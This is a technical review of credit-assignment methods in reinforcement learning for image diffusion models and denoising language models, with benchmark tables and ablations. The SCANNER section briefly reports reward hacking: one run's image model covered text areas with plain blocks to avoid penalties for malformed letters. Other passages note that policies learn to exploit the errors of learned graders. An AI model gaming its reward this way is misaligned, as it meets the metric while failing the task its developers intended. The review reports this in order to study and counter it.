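On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, credit for object composition, text accuracy and ImageReward was concentrated in the noisy early steps. Credit for aesthetic score, PickScore, HPSv2 and agreement with the prompt was spread almost evenly across the steps. These results contradict the idea that taste depends mainly on the last steps.

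Chen and colleagues compared ReCAST with fixed weights in two settings, each with four rewards, three seeds and five ways of dividing the weight among the rewards. In the setting with text accuracy, the combined reward averaged 2.920 with ReCAST and 2.867 with fixed weights, and ReCAST scored higher in 11 of 15 matched pairs. In the setting with GenEval, the averages were nearly equal, at 2.878 with ReCAST and 2.881 with fixed weights.

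In both settings, ReCAST scored higher on average than fixed weights on four reward models not used in training. In the GenEval setting, however, it won only 9 or 10 of the 15 pairs on each model, and two equally good methods would produce 10 or more wins for ReCAST about 15% of the time. Training in this setting also lowered general image quality. The score from HPSv3, one of the four models, fell from 9.19 before training to 8.02 with fixed weights and to 8.58 with ReCAST, about half the drop.

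### Language models that denoise

Some language models generate text in a similar way, starting with every position masked and revealing a few tokens at each step, in any order. All tokens revealed in one step depend on the same earlier state and not on each other. If a step reveals both digits of 68, the resulting change in the chance of success is credited to the pair, and dividing it between the 6 and the 8 requires further assumptions.

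Monsefi, Culver and colleagues (2026), in *DACA-GRPO*, credit the step as a whole. At every step the model computes probabilities for all masked positions, including those it doesn't reveal yet. Their progress score is the average increase in log-probability, at the positions still masked, of the tokens that eventually appear there. If revealing a multiplication sign raises that average from −2.0 to −1.2, the step's progress is 0.8. The method standardizes the score across the batch to get $\bar\delta$ and changes the advantage of every token revealed at that step to

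$$\tilde{A} = A\,(1 + \lambda\bar\delta)$$

The calculation reuses probabilities that the model has already computed and adds less than 1% to the training time. However, it measures progress towards the model's own answer, even when that answer is wrong. In that case, a step that increased the model's confidence in the answer gets more blame. This is reasonable if the step introduced the error, but a correct step that made the later error easier to predict also gets more blame.

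The researchers added the progress score to three existing training methods for LLaDA-8B-Instruct. With answers of up to 256 tokens, it raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.4 to 3.1 points. The largest gain was on Sudoku with a method called wd1, where the share of correctly filled cells rose from 40.5% to 76.1%. The numbers in a Sudoku constrain each other tightly, so one revealed cell can settle several others. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic, the score lowered one method's accuracy from 62.5% to 60.1% with short answers. (The full DACA-GRPO method also includes a better estimate of the text's probability, which these figures leave out.)

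In *DTCA*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to assign separate credit to tokens revealed in the same step. Before training, they reveal each of the two tokens in a step alone and measure how much the model's confidence rises at the remaining positions. Doing this during training would take too much compute, and the results vary between samples, so they average the results by part of speech. Verbs had the largest effect, followed by nouns and proper nouns, while words such as "the" and "of" had little effect. Each part of speech then gets a fixed weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which multiplies the advantage of its tokens.

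Such weights can't distinguish a good token from a bad one of the same kind. The 68 and the 78 are both numerals, so they always get the same weight. DTCA also uses the weights to select which steps to train on, and it rescales updates according to their effect on the model's uncertainty. The table shows accuracy for LLaDA-8B-Instruct on 500 MATH problems, by maximum answer length. RLDF is an earlier method that DTCA builds on:

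| Training | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30.8 | 36.4 | 39.2 |
| RLDF | 36.2 | 41.2 | 42.6 |
| DTCA, equal credit within a step | 36.2 | 39.4 | 41.2 |
| DTCA | 39.8 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

Unequal credit within a step added 2.8 to 3.6 points at the shortest and longest limits and 3.8 at the middle one, a large effect for weights that vary so little. Without unequal credit, DTCA did no better than RLDF at any length, even with its other two changes. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points on the 500 test problems, so the ablation would need several training runs to show how much of the difference comes from grammar.

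## Credit across the regions of an image

The methods that assign credit to denoising steps still give every part of the image the same credit, so a malformed hand also lowers the credit for a well-drawn face.

### A separate ratio for each patch

Credit for single regions is possible because the sampler adds independent noise to every part of the image. The network processes the image as patches, small squares that it treats as tokens, and the log-probability of a denoising step is a sum over them:

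$$\log \pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta t} \mid x_t) = \sum_p \ell_p, \qquad \ell_p = -\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta t,p} - \mu_{\theta,p}(x_t)\|^2}{2 s_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training code can therefore compare the new policy with the old one patch by patch, and give each patch $p$ its own advantage $A_p$:

$$\rho_p = \exp\big(\ell_p^{\,\theta} - \ell_p^{\,\text{old}}\big), \qquad \text{maximize} \;\sum_p \min\big(\rho_p A_p,\ \text{clip}(\rho_p, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_p\big)$$

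*SGA-Flow-GRPO* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this form. *CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) divides the exponent by the number of values in a patch.

Using a separate ratio for each patch changes training even if all patches share one advantage. Suppose an update has raised one patch's ratio to 1.3 and lowered another's to 0.8. A whole-image ratio computed by averaging their logarithms would be 1.02, so clipping at 0.2 would not affect it. With separate ratios and a positive advantage, the first patch's ratio is already past the clipping limit, so raising it further would not improve the objective, but raising the second patch's ratio still would.

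The patches aren't fully separate because, as Yu and Lu point out, each patch's mean $\mu_{\theta,p}(x_t)$ depends on the whole noisy image. Noise in the plate's patches at an early step can affect whether an apple appears beside the plate several steps later. Exact credit for the plate's patches would include that effect. Crediting them only with the plate's own score leaves it out, which makes the update less noisy but more biased, much as a low $\lambda$ does in generalized advantage estimation.

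### Two words in two posters

Suppose a prompt asks for a poster with two words, and a scorer rates each word separately. Poster A scores 1.0 for the first word and 0.2 for the second. Poster B scores 0.6 and 0.8. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.7, so in a group of two GRPO gives A an advantage of −1 and B an advantage of +1. Comparing the posters one word at a time gives different credit:

| | A, word 1 | A, word 2 | B, word 1 | B, word 2 |
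|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Credit from the image average | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Credit from each word's own scores | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The image average favours B and penalizes A's perfect first word. It has the wrong sign for two of the four words.

The comparison has to be between scores for the same word, not the same position, because a word may be at the top of one poster and at the bottom of another. In *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) normalized the scores at fixed positions, and the reward oscillated during training. The reward rose furthest when they compared the same word across images.

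### Strengthening one advantage in some places

The cheapest regional methods keep a single advantage for the image and only vary its strength. Shen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, use the attention that the generator computes anyway between image patches and the words of the prompt. At each step this gives a heatmap $H_t$, which they rescale into coefficients between 1 and a maximum $\lambda$:

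$$A_t(p) = A\,C_t(p), \qquad C_t(p) = 1 + (\lambda-1)\,\frac{H_t(p)-\min H_t}{\max H_t-\min H_t}$$

For a prompt about a bicycle, patches that show the bicycle get larger updates than patches that show the road or sky. This can reduce noise. If a tenth of the patches carry all the signal, all patches are equally noisy, and $\lambda$ is 2, the signal-to-noise ratio rises by about 75%.

But the coefficients are always positive, so every region of the image gets credit of the same sign. In the poster example, a map that highlights both words would give each word in A a credit of −2 and the background −1. The perfect first word would get twice the blame it gets from broadcasting.

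Shen and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with STAR and reached 0.976 on GenEval, against the 0.95 they list for Flow-GRPO, the broadcasting method. The largest gain was in binding attributes to the right objects, which rose from 0.86 to 0.94. STAR added less than 2% to the training time. The size of its advantage is uncertain, because Tong and colleagues reached 0.967 when they ran Flow-GRPO on the same model. Their Flow-GRPO run on PickScore also ended at 24.02, above STAR's 23.60, though the runs may differ in length and settings. Some of STAR's gain could also come from its coefficients, which never fall below 1 and so give the reward more weight relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model.

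Building a separate heatmap for each object or attribute in the prompt did not improve results further. This is unsurprising because the method combines the heatmaps before multiplying them all by the same advantage.

### Why a gradient map needs inverting

Yang and colleagues' method, SGA-Flow-GRPO, also rescales one advantage, but takes its map from the gradient of a reward model with respect to the image. The largest gradients often fell on regions that had little to do with the prompt, although Yang and colleagues had expected large gradients where the image matched it. They therefore inverted the map, giving the most credit to regions with small gradients.

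A gradient shows which changes would raise the score, not how much each part of the image contributes to it. Suppose one part of the score is $-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ measures how well the image shows an apple. A perfect apple has $x = 1$, and the slope there is zero because no small change can improve it. A half-formed apple with $x = 0.5$ has a slope of 1, even though it contributes less to the score.

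Inverting the map only partly corrects this. A patch of sky that has little effect on the reward also has a gradient near zero, so it gets as much credit as the perfect apple. Inversion also works better for good images than bad ones. If the prompt asks for apples on a blue plate and the plate is green, changing the plate would raise the score, so its gradient is large and its weight is small. This is right when the advantage is positive, because training reinforces the apples and mostly leaves the plate alone. But when the advantage is negative, training mostly penalizes the apples instead of the plate. DATC, the gradient method for text, avoids this problem because its weights depend on the sign of the advantage.

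The map itself is

$$S_p = \text{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{G_p - \text{median}(G)}{\tau\,\text{MAD}(G)}\right)$$

where $G_p$ is the size of the gradient and MAD is the median distance of the values from their median. Using medians keeps a few extreme gradients from distorting the scale. Yang and colleagues reject image segmentation because its hard boundaries can exclude important patches, and they present their map as a smooth alternative. In fact it is nearly binary at $\tau = 0.1$, the setting that worked best. By the definition of the MAD, about half the positions lie at least one MAD from the median, and there the weight is below 0.0001 or above 0.9999. Since 0.1 was also the largest value they tried, a smoother map might have worked better.

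### Training directly on the gradient

Developers had earlier used reward gradients for a purpose that suits them better. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, all from 2023, adjust the generator so that the reward model's score rises, by backpropagating from the score through the image and into the network that drew it:

$$\nabla_\theta R = \sum_p \frac{\partial R}{\partial x_{0,p}}\,\frac{\partial x_{0,p}}{\partial \theta}$$

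Here $x_{0,p}$ is patch $p$ of the finished image. This is the finest-grained form of regional credit, because every value in every patch gets its own direction and size of change. The generator doesn't need to try alternatives and compare their scores. A large gradient on the green plate is useful in this case because it directly changes how the network draws the plate.

Backpropagating through all the denoising steps takes a lot of memory. ReFL therefore backpropagates through a single late step, chosen at random. DRaFT can use all the steps or only the last few, and AlignProp varies the number at random. Training only the late steps limits how much the layout can change, because the early steps determine most of it.

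The reward also has to be differentiable, which excludes GenEval. Its detectors count objects, and a slight change to the pixels doesn't turn four apples into three. A differentiable reward model brings another risk, since its gradient points towards whatever raises the score, including pixel patterns that the model overrates. A policy gradient can exploit such errors too, but only after finding them by sampling.

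SGA-Flow-GRPO combines the two approaches. In its main runs, GenEval alone sets the advantage, and the gradients of PickScore and ImageReward determine only where the update goes. The map therefore shows where a preference score is sensitive, which may not be the location of the error that GenEval detected.

### A close result without regional credit

Yang and colleagues compared several methods on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which scored 0.63 on GenEval before training:

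| Training | Credit by region | GenEval | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | no | 0.92 | 4,800 |
| TempFlow-GRPO | no | 0.94 | 3,000 |
| DiffusionNFT | no | 0.94 | 1,700 |
| SGA-Flow-GRPO | yes | 0.95 | 1,800 |

DiffusionNFT came within 0.01 of the regional method in slightly fewer steps. *DiffusionNFT* (2025) reports a higher score, with the same model going from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, starting without guidance (a sampling technique that strengthens the influence of the prompt). *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports 0.95 for DiffusionNFT and achieves 0.96 with a method that changes how training estimates an image's likelihood.

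A generator can learn to satisfy nearly all of GenEval's prompts from one score per image. Published scores for DiffusionNFT alone range from 0.94 to 0.98, so a 0.01 lead for a method that uses regional credit is no evidence that regional credit helps.

The ablation by Yang and colleagues is more informative. Replacing the whole-image ratio with patch ratios, while keeping one advantage for all patches, accounted for most of the gain in speed over Flow-GRPO. Adding the gradient map hardly changed the speed but raised the test score somewhat. Much of the benefit therefore came from clipping each patch separately rather than from estimating which patches deserved credit.

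### Marking the flaws

People can also mark an image's flaws directly. In 2024, Liang and colleagues had annotators mark where generated images looked wrong or contradicted the prompt, and trained a model to predict such marks as a heatmap for new images. A heatmap can mark a flaw like a sixth finger, even though no small change to the pixels would remove it. Focus-N-Fix (2025) uses a heatmap to concentrate fine-tuning on problem regions. ImageDoctor, a later system, combines heatmaps with separate scores for several aspects of the image.

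Hu and colleagues object that advantages built from such heatmaps compare the same position across images, though that position can contain a hand in one image and grass in the next. A single heatmap also doesn't show which requirement of the prompt each flaw violates. Newer methods therefore start from the requirements and look for the region that belongs to each. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (2026) gives separate advantages to semantic regions in image editing, where the quality of an edit can vary across the picture. CAST assigns separate advantages for the objects and attributes in a prompt, and SCANNER, Hu and colleagues' method, does so for words.

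### CAST and its itemised checks

Yu and Lu first examined the rewards in common use. They collected 307,772 images from four strong open generators and scored each with PickScore and with GenEval 2, a harder successor to GenEval that checks every object, count, attribute and relation in a prompt. Average PickScores ranged from 0.887 to 0.907 across the four generators, with a standard deviation of less than 5% of the mean. Average GenEval 2 scores ranged from 0.734 to 0.829, and the spread was about four times as large. For pairs of images from the same prompt, the two scorers gave the higher score to the same image in only 52.5% to 56.7% of cases, where chance would give 50%.

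They conclude that preference scores are too bunched to be useful for strong generators. Bunching alone doesn't establish this, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 0.89, 0.90 and 0.91 produce the same advantages as 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so bunching is a problem only if the small differences are mostly noise. The low agreement is stronger evidence, because it means training on PickScore would often reinforce the image that follows the prompt less closely, although people may prefer that image, as PickScore predicts.

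CAST makes separate use of each check. It generates a prompt from a graph of objects, attributes and relations, so the list of requirements exists before any image does. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, then looks at each of 16 images and answers one question per requirement, such as how many cows there are. The probability it gives to the correct answer is the score. CAST normalizes the scores for each requirement $k$ across the group to get an advantage $A_k$, and uses the model's attention to find where in the image the evidence lies. With $w_{k,p}$ for the attention on patch $p$, scaled to average 1 over the image, the patch gets

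$$M_p = \sum_k A_k\,w_{k,p}$$

The code limits this to between −5 and 5. Unlike STAR, CAST can reward the apples and penalize the plate in the same image. This lets it use separate scores for count and colour in the earlier example of two images that each scored 0.5.

Assigning credit with attention maps is more difficult when the feedback concerns two properties of the same object. If the apples have the right colour but the wrong number, a positive and a negative advantage apply to the same patches and partly cancel. A count also doesn't belong to any single region. When the prompt asks for five monkeys and the image contains four, each monkey may be drawn perfectly, so any division of the blame among them is a convention, as with Shapley values. A missing object has no patches, so the attention map has no correct region to highlight.

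Yu and Lu also measured when the layout forms. At each denoising step, they used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how well the predicted clean image matched the prompt. The match improved steeply, then levelled off after 11% of denoising for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, 14% for Qwen-Image-2512 and 21% for FLUX.2-dev. CAST therefore adds noise at only two of the 50 steps, chosen at random from this early phase, and runs the others deterministically.

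The experimenters trained FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512 with 2,048 images and 128 updates each. The quality columns give the overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench:

| Training | FLUX.2, GenEval 2 | Quality | Qwen-Image, GenEval 2 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 83.16 | 52.84 | 78.02 | 50.68 |
| Flow-GRPO, aesthetic score | 81.85 | 53.34 | 77.90 | 50.11 |
| Flow-GRPO, average of the checks | 84.54 | 52.73 | 79.59 | 50.70 |
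| CAST | 85.95 | 53.44 | 80.81 | 51.32 |

CAST improved on the base models by 2.8 points, about twice as much as Flow-GRPO did with the same checks, and needed almost no extra computing time. The paper's headline ratios, 1.93 for FLUX.2 and 3.07 for Qwen-Image, come from 50 difficult prompts that Yu and Lu selected before training, using images from the untrained FLUX.2. Over all 800 prompts, the ratios are 2.0 and 1.8.

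An ablation on FLUX.2 separates the parts of the method:

| Advantage | Map | GenEval 2 | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image | none | 84.54 | 52.73 |
| One per image | combined attention | 84.91 | 53.06 |
| One per requirement | none | 85.12 | 52.98 |
| One per requirement | maps shuffled | 85.00 | 52.89 |
| One per requirement | matching maps | 85.95 | 53.44 |

The second row resembles STAR because it strengthens a single advantage in some places. It gained 0.4 points. Normalizing each requirement separately gained 0.6 points without any map. With the matching maps, the gain reached 1.4 points, and assigning the maps to the wrong requirements removed most of that gain. Shuffling DATC's token weights had a similar effect, so there is some evidence in both text and images that it matters where the credit goes.

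These differences are small, though, and less certain than the paper's standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3 suggest. The deviations come from generating four sets of images with each trained model, so they don't show how much the score would vary if Yu and Lu repeated the training. That variation could easily matter after only 128 updates. The same vision-language model supplied the rewards and graded GenEval 2, so CAST may have learned some of that model's mistakes.

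### SCANNER and the blame for single words

Text in images suits regional credit because each word has a clear location and a correct form. Flow-GRPO usually relies on optical character recognition (OCR) to read the text in the finished image and compare it with the prompt. Hu and colleagues found that OCR systems often read a malformed letter as the letter it was probably meant to be, so training rewards the defect.

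The reward model, TextDART, is a version of Qwen3-VL-8B fine-tuned to locate each piece of text, transcribe it and mark malformed characters. It isn't given the prompt, so the expected word can't influence how it transcribes a smudge. Half of a word's reward depends on spelling and half on the absence of defects. On English test images, TextDART detected malformed text with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for TextPecker, the best earlier system. Ordinary OCR scored zero because it can't report defects.

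SCANNER converts these rewards into regional credit by normalizing each word's reward across the images in the group and applying the result to the patches that the word covers. If a word is missing, its reward is 0, and SCANNER applies the penalty to the area where the word appeared in the other images. It also divides each word's credit by the word's area. If one word covers 40 patches and another covers 400, each patch of the smaller word gets ten times the weight, so both words have the same total influence. Without this correction, large titles dominated the updates and small text improved less.

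All patches of a word share one ratio. In Hu and colleagues' tests, sharing a ratio within each word gave a higher final reward than using a separate ratio for each patch, which did better than using one ratio for the whole image. A whole-image ratio lets a defective region trigger clipping, which stops the update everywhere. Separate patch ratios can clip one half of a letter and not the other.

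The positions of the words aren't settled in the early, noisy steps, so SCANNER starts with the ordinary whole-image advantage and shifts to the regional one as the noise decreases. CAST does the opposite, applying regional credit only in the early phase, because the layout forms then. Both arguments are reasonable, since early noise has the most influence on the layout, but the noise under a word's final position may not be what put the word there. Hu and colleagues tested SCANNER's schedule, whereas every version in CAST's ablation used the same early steps. The experiments therefore favour SCANNER's approach for text but don't show which approach is better for objects.

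With Qwen-Image-2512 and TextDART's judgments throughout, the results on English prompts were:

| Credit | Correct words (%) | Edit distance (lower is better) | Quality of unrequested text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for all the text, broadcast | 84.6 | 18.8 | 0.287 |
| Average of the word scores, broadcast | 86.7 | 19.4 | 0.289 |
| Regional credit at every step | 85.7 | 17.3 | 0.368 |
| Whole-image credit first, then regional | 87.8 | 13.4 | 0.496 |

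The columns come from three different benchmarks. Averaging the word scores, without any regional credit, gave two-thirds of the total gain in the share of correct words and did better than using regional credit at every step. On the other two measures, averaging did little or nothing, and almost all the improvement came from SCANNER's regional credit and its schedule. The last column is the weakest evidence because TextDART itself supplied the scores.

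A blind test with ten people gives some independent support. They compared four versions of an image and chose the one with the most accurate text. They picked SCANNER's version 47% of the time, TextPecker's 23%, the untrained model's 21%, and the OCR-trained model's 9%, so in their judgment training on OCR had made the text worse.

In one SCANNER run, the model exploited the reward in a new way, by covering the places for text with plain blocks, which contain no malformed letters. To stop this, Hu and colleagues made the penalty for drifting from the original model twice as large in the background as in text regions. Removing the penalty from text regions caused the model to add stray letters.

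### Better scores or better placement

A simpler alternative to regional credit is a better score for the whole image. *SpatialReward* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses object detectors and a vision-language model to check positions, counts, colours and orientations. An image with four apples instead of the requested three gets $e^{-1} = 0.37$ for its count. The method combines the results into a single reward, which Flow-GRPO applies across the whole image. Zhou and colleagues hypothesize that spatial accuracy depends more on rewards of this kind than on refinements to the training algorithm.

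The experiments with CAST partly support them. On FLUX.2, replacing the aesthetic score with the average of the checks raised the GenEval 2 score by 2.7 points, and CAST's finer credit added 1.4. On Qwen-Image, the two gains were 1.7 and 1.2. However, the first gain should be large, because it comes from replacing an irrelevant reward with one that matches the test.

Hu and colleagues' results for text point the other way. They trained FLUX.1-dev, which initially got 50.3% of words right, with several rewards:

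| Reward | Broadcast | SCANNER |
|---|---|---|
| OCR | 68.6 | 80.9 |
| TextPecker | 77.2 | 80.7 |
| TextDART | not reported | 83.4 |

Under broadcasting, replacing the OCR reward with the defect-aware TextPecker gained 8.6 points. Keeping OCR but replacing broadcasting with SCANNER gained 12.3, and under SCANNER the two rewards gave the same result on this measure. But the switch to SCANNER also replaced one score for all the text with a score for each word, so the 12.3 points reflect both richer feedback and finer credit. The OCR reward also still missed defects. On another benchmark, switching to SCANNER made edit distance slightly worse with OCR but improved it from 63.2 to 58.1 with TextPecker.

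## Choosing and testing a credit assignment method

Anyone who replaces broadcasting has to choose the unit of credit, the reference for judging each choice, and the source of the feedback. They also have to decide whether the credits must add up to the outcome, how credit enters the update, and how much of the final reward to keep. They can err in either direction on each of these decisions.

### Six design decisions

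If the unit that receives credit is too large, a decisive action gets the same credit as everything else in the unit. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) argues that when GRPO trains an agent, reasoning tokens dominate the update, even though the result depends mostly on a few actions. If the unit is too small, the method has to make distinctions that the feedback doesn't contain. *ProCredit* (2026) gave agents a progress reward for each turn and compared crediting the whole turn with spreading the same reward over its tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter model, agents trained with turn credit completed 8.3 percentage points more tasks than those trained with token credit, which did worse than GRPO. The lead over token credit was 3.6 points at 9 billion parameters, less than the variation between runs of the token version, and it disappeared at 35 billion.

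GRPO uses the broadest reference, the average result for the prompt, so each unit is credited with whatever else happened in the sample. A single alternative action is a narrower reference, but the credit then depends on which alternative the designer picked. The policy's average result from the same state is between the two in breadth and gives the true advantage, but estimating it requires sampled continuations or a critic.

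A checker for final results is usually the hardest source of feedback to exploit, but it can't detect faults that leave the result unchanged, and it gives no gradient when every sample in a group fails. A learned grader can score every step, but the policy then learns to produce steps that the grader overrates.

If credits must add up to the outcome, adding filler can't increase a sample's total credit. But the rule also requires the whole outcome to be distributed, even when chance caused part of it or when the fault has no location, as when something is missing. Without the rule, samples with more units can dominate the update. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) rescales the token weights to keep each answer's total fixed. Unusually, it gives smaller weights to the tokens that are most sensitive to counterfactual changes.

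The same credits can produce very different updates depending on how they enter training. In the earlier four-step answer with the dropped minus sign, the true advantages were +0.1, −0.4, 0 and −0.2:

| How credit enters | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting, for comparison | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Reward, added up over later steps | −0.50 | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
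| Advantage | +0.10 | −0.40 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Weight on the broadcast credit | −0.29 | −1.14 | 0 | −0.57 |
| Mask that keeps the two largest | 0 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |

(The weights are the sizes of the credits, scaled to average 1.)

Using credit as a reward has the same effect as $\lambda = 1$ in generalized advantage estimation, so each step's credit includes the noise of later steps. Using it as an advantage avoids that noise, but is correct only if each credit already includes delayed effects. *DRACO* (2026) takes this approach, keeping GRPO's reward and normalization but replacing the single multiplier with one per step. A positive weight limits the damage from a bad score, but here it penalizes the helpful first step. A mask saves computation, but a decisive unit the mask omits gets no direct update.

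The last decision is how far to mix local credit with the final reward. *Using Experience Twice* (2026) sets a token's advantage to

$$A^{\text{token}} = A^{\text{GRPO}} + \alpha\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the change in the token's log-probability when the model also sees a rubric. At $\alpha = 0$ this is plain GRPO, and at a large $\alpha$ the model learns mainly to write what the rubric makes more probable. Even a small $\alpha$ doesn't always keep the final reward in charge. When all samples in a group fail, $A^{\text{GRPO}}$ is zero and $\Delta$ alone determines the direction. That may rescue a useful training problem, but the outcome can't correct a misleading rubric there.

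### Three applications

These considerations suggest different starting points for different tasks:

| Decision | Checkable maths | Long coding task | Image with several required objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Segment of the solution | Turn | Region for each requirement |
| Reference | The model's own continuations | Actions from a restored sandbox, or a turn-level critic | Same requirement in other images for the prompt |
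| Feedback | Answer checker | Hidden tests, with build errors as extra information | A check for each object, count and attribute |
| Add up to the outcome? | Yes | Only on average | Not necessarily |
| Enters as | Advantage | Advantage, with tool output masked | One advantage per requirement |
| Final reward | Defines the goal | Defines the goal | Also covers overall quality and missing objects |

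Broadcasting is a sensible first choice for short maths problems because samples take little compute and the checker is reliable. Continuations are worth trying if they improve accuracy for the same total computation. Zhang finds no systematic answer to whether a fixed budget should go to many samples with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, and conjectures that precise credit becomes worthwhile as samples get longer.

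Running eight continuations from every turn of a 64-turn coding task would take 512 partial runs, equivalent to roughly 256 full ones. Zhang notes that resetting a sandbox alone can take seconds to minutes. Restarting from only three selected turns takes 24 partial runs, but the selection may miss the decisive turn. Intermediate tests take less compute. The training code should reward the change in the share of tests passed, because rewarding the share itself would give credit to idle turns. The change can still mislead when an agent removes an old function before writing its replacement. This may break six tests for several turns, so the agent's credit needs to include the later recovery.

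For an image meant to show three red apples on a blue plate, a colour score can be assigned to the apples or the plate, but a count score needs a larger region that includes any place where an apple is missing. The closest counterpart in text is *AnchorCredit* (2026), which gives separate credit to the fields of a structured answer, such as a product's weight and dimensions, and to the reasoning behind each field. Assigning reasoning to fields by sentence gave slightly lower errors for weight and dimensions than assigning it by token, though token assignment did slightly better on a third measure. Matching each score to the right field or object probably helps more than drawing very fine boundaries.

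### Where to use sparse and dense feedback

The choice of feedback also depends on which model is learning. Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a "reward-density principle" in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*. Under this principle, when problems with checkable answers are scarce, a developer should use them to train a strong model with sparse rewards, then use dense feedback to teach a smaller model what the strong model learned.

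Their main experiment aimed to produce the best possible Qwen3-1.7B. One route trained it directly with GRPO. The other used the same problems to train an 8-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO, then trained the small model on the teacher's text, and finally used on-policy distillation. The table gives average accuracy over 16 samples per problem:

| Training of the 1.7B model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
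|---|---|---|
| Direct GRPO | 75.9 | 19.8 |
| Both transfer stages, teacher without GRPO | 71.5 | 15.0 |
| Teacher's text only, teacher with GRPO | 76.0 | 22.4 |
| On-policy distillation only, teacher with GRPO | 77.6 | 23.0 |
| Both transfer stages, teacher with GRPO | 79.3 | 25.2 |

The two teachers gave equally dense feedback, but the results differed by 7.8 points on MATH-500, so what the teacher had learned mattered more than the density of its feedback. A 14-billion-parameter teacher with GRPO did no better on MATH-500 than the 8-billion-parameter one, at 78.6%.

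Sparse rewards became useful again after the transfer. In a separate test, Sang and colleagues used half the problems for the teacher and the transfer, which brought the small model to 75.4%. GRPO on the other half then raised it to 78.5%, while the same number of updates on the half already used reached only 75.7%. Using all the problems for the teacher and the transfer still gave a slightly better result.

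The methods ranked in the same order in other experiments. A Llama-3.1-8B model scored 59.8% on MATH-500 with direct GRPO, 55.4% after transfer from a 70-billion-parameter teacher without GRPO training, and 62.1% when that teacher was trained with GRPO first. In programming, transfer from a trained teacher beat direct GRPO by 3.3 points on HumanEval and 3.8 on MBPP.

But the experiments hold the number of labelled problems fixed, not the amount of computation. Training a 70-billion-parameter teacher for one small model might not be worth the computation if labels are cheap. The reported errors also reflect variation across test problems, not across training runs. The results support the order of training in this setting, but they don't show that dense feedback is better than sparse feedback for the same model with the same information.

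*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes a more general tradeoff between dense rewards and strong credit calculations, in which either can make up for the lack of the other. If each of 64 turns has its own reward, the method only has to divide credit within turns. If the only reward comes at the end, a critic or counterfactual comparison has to identify which turns mattered. The paper uses this tradeoff to explain why step rewards with simple credit assignment can compete with outcome rewards and elaborate credit assignment, but its argument is informal, with no theorem.

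The argument holds best when both approaches are used to find the causes of the same outcome. It holds exactly for potential-based shaping, whose bonus can have the same effect as a baseline. But a step grader can mark the claim that 24 is prime as wrong, which no calculation from correct final answers can do. Incorrect dense rewards can also change the goal. In SDPO's ablation, richer feedback and finer credit each helped, which suggests that the two aren't always substitutes in practice.

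### When random rewards improve a model

A higher score after training doesn't show that the credit was right, or even that the reward was. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the answer checker with increasingly poor substitutes. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500:

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| It is correct | 29.1 |
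| It matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| It matches a selected wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| It contains a boxed expression | 13.8 |

Rewarding the Qwen model by coin flip produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct rewards, even though a coin flip contains no information about the answer. Random and wrong rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage for the Qwen model too. The other rewards changed its score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

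Training changed how the model reasoned. Before training, it wrote Python-like code in about 65% of its answers, though it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to over 90%, even with spurious rewards. However, if the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the total score only to 60.9%, a gain of 11.5 points. The switch to code by itself therefore explains at most about half of the 21.4-point gain.

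Shao and colleagues attribute the amplification to clipping. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1. Clipping therefore never stops the probability from increasing, but it does stop further decreases once the probability falls below 0.72. As a result, random updates that would otherwise cancel out can favour what the model already tends to do.

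Other researchers dispute this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the cause is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, considers the question open. It reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given only the first 60% of each problem, while Llama3.1-8B could complete 3.8%.

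Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that random rewards also improved some OLMo-2 checkpoints on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the whole explanation. They trained two checkpoints, one from the end of pre-training and one from slightly later, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the answers came from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. The starting model therefore affects the result even when the training data are identical.

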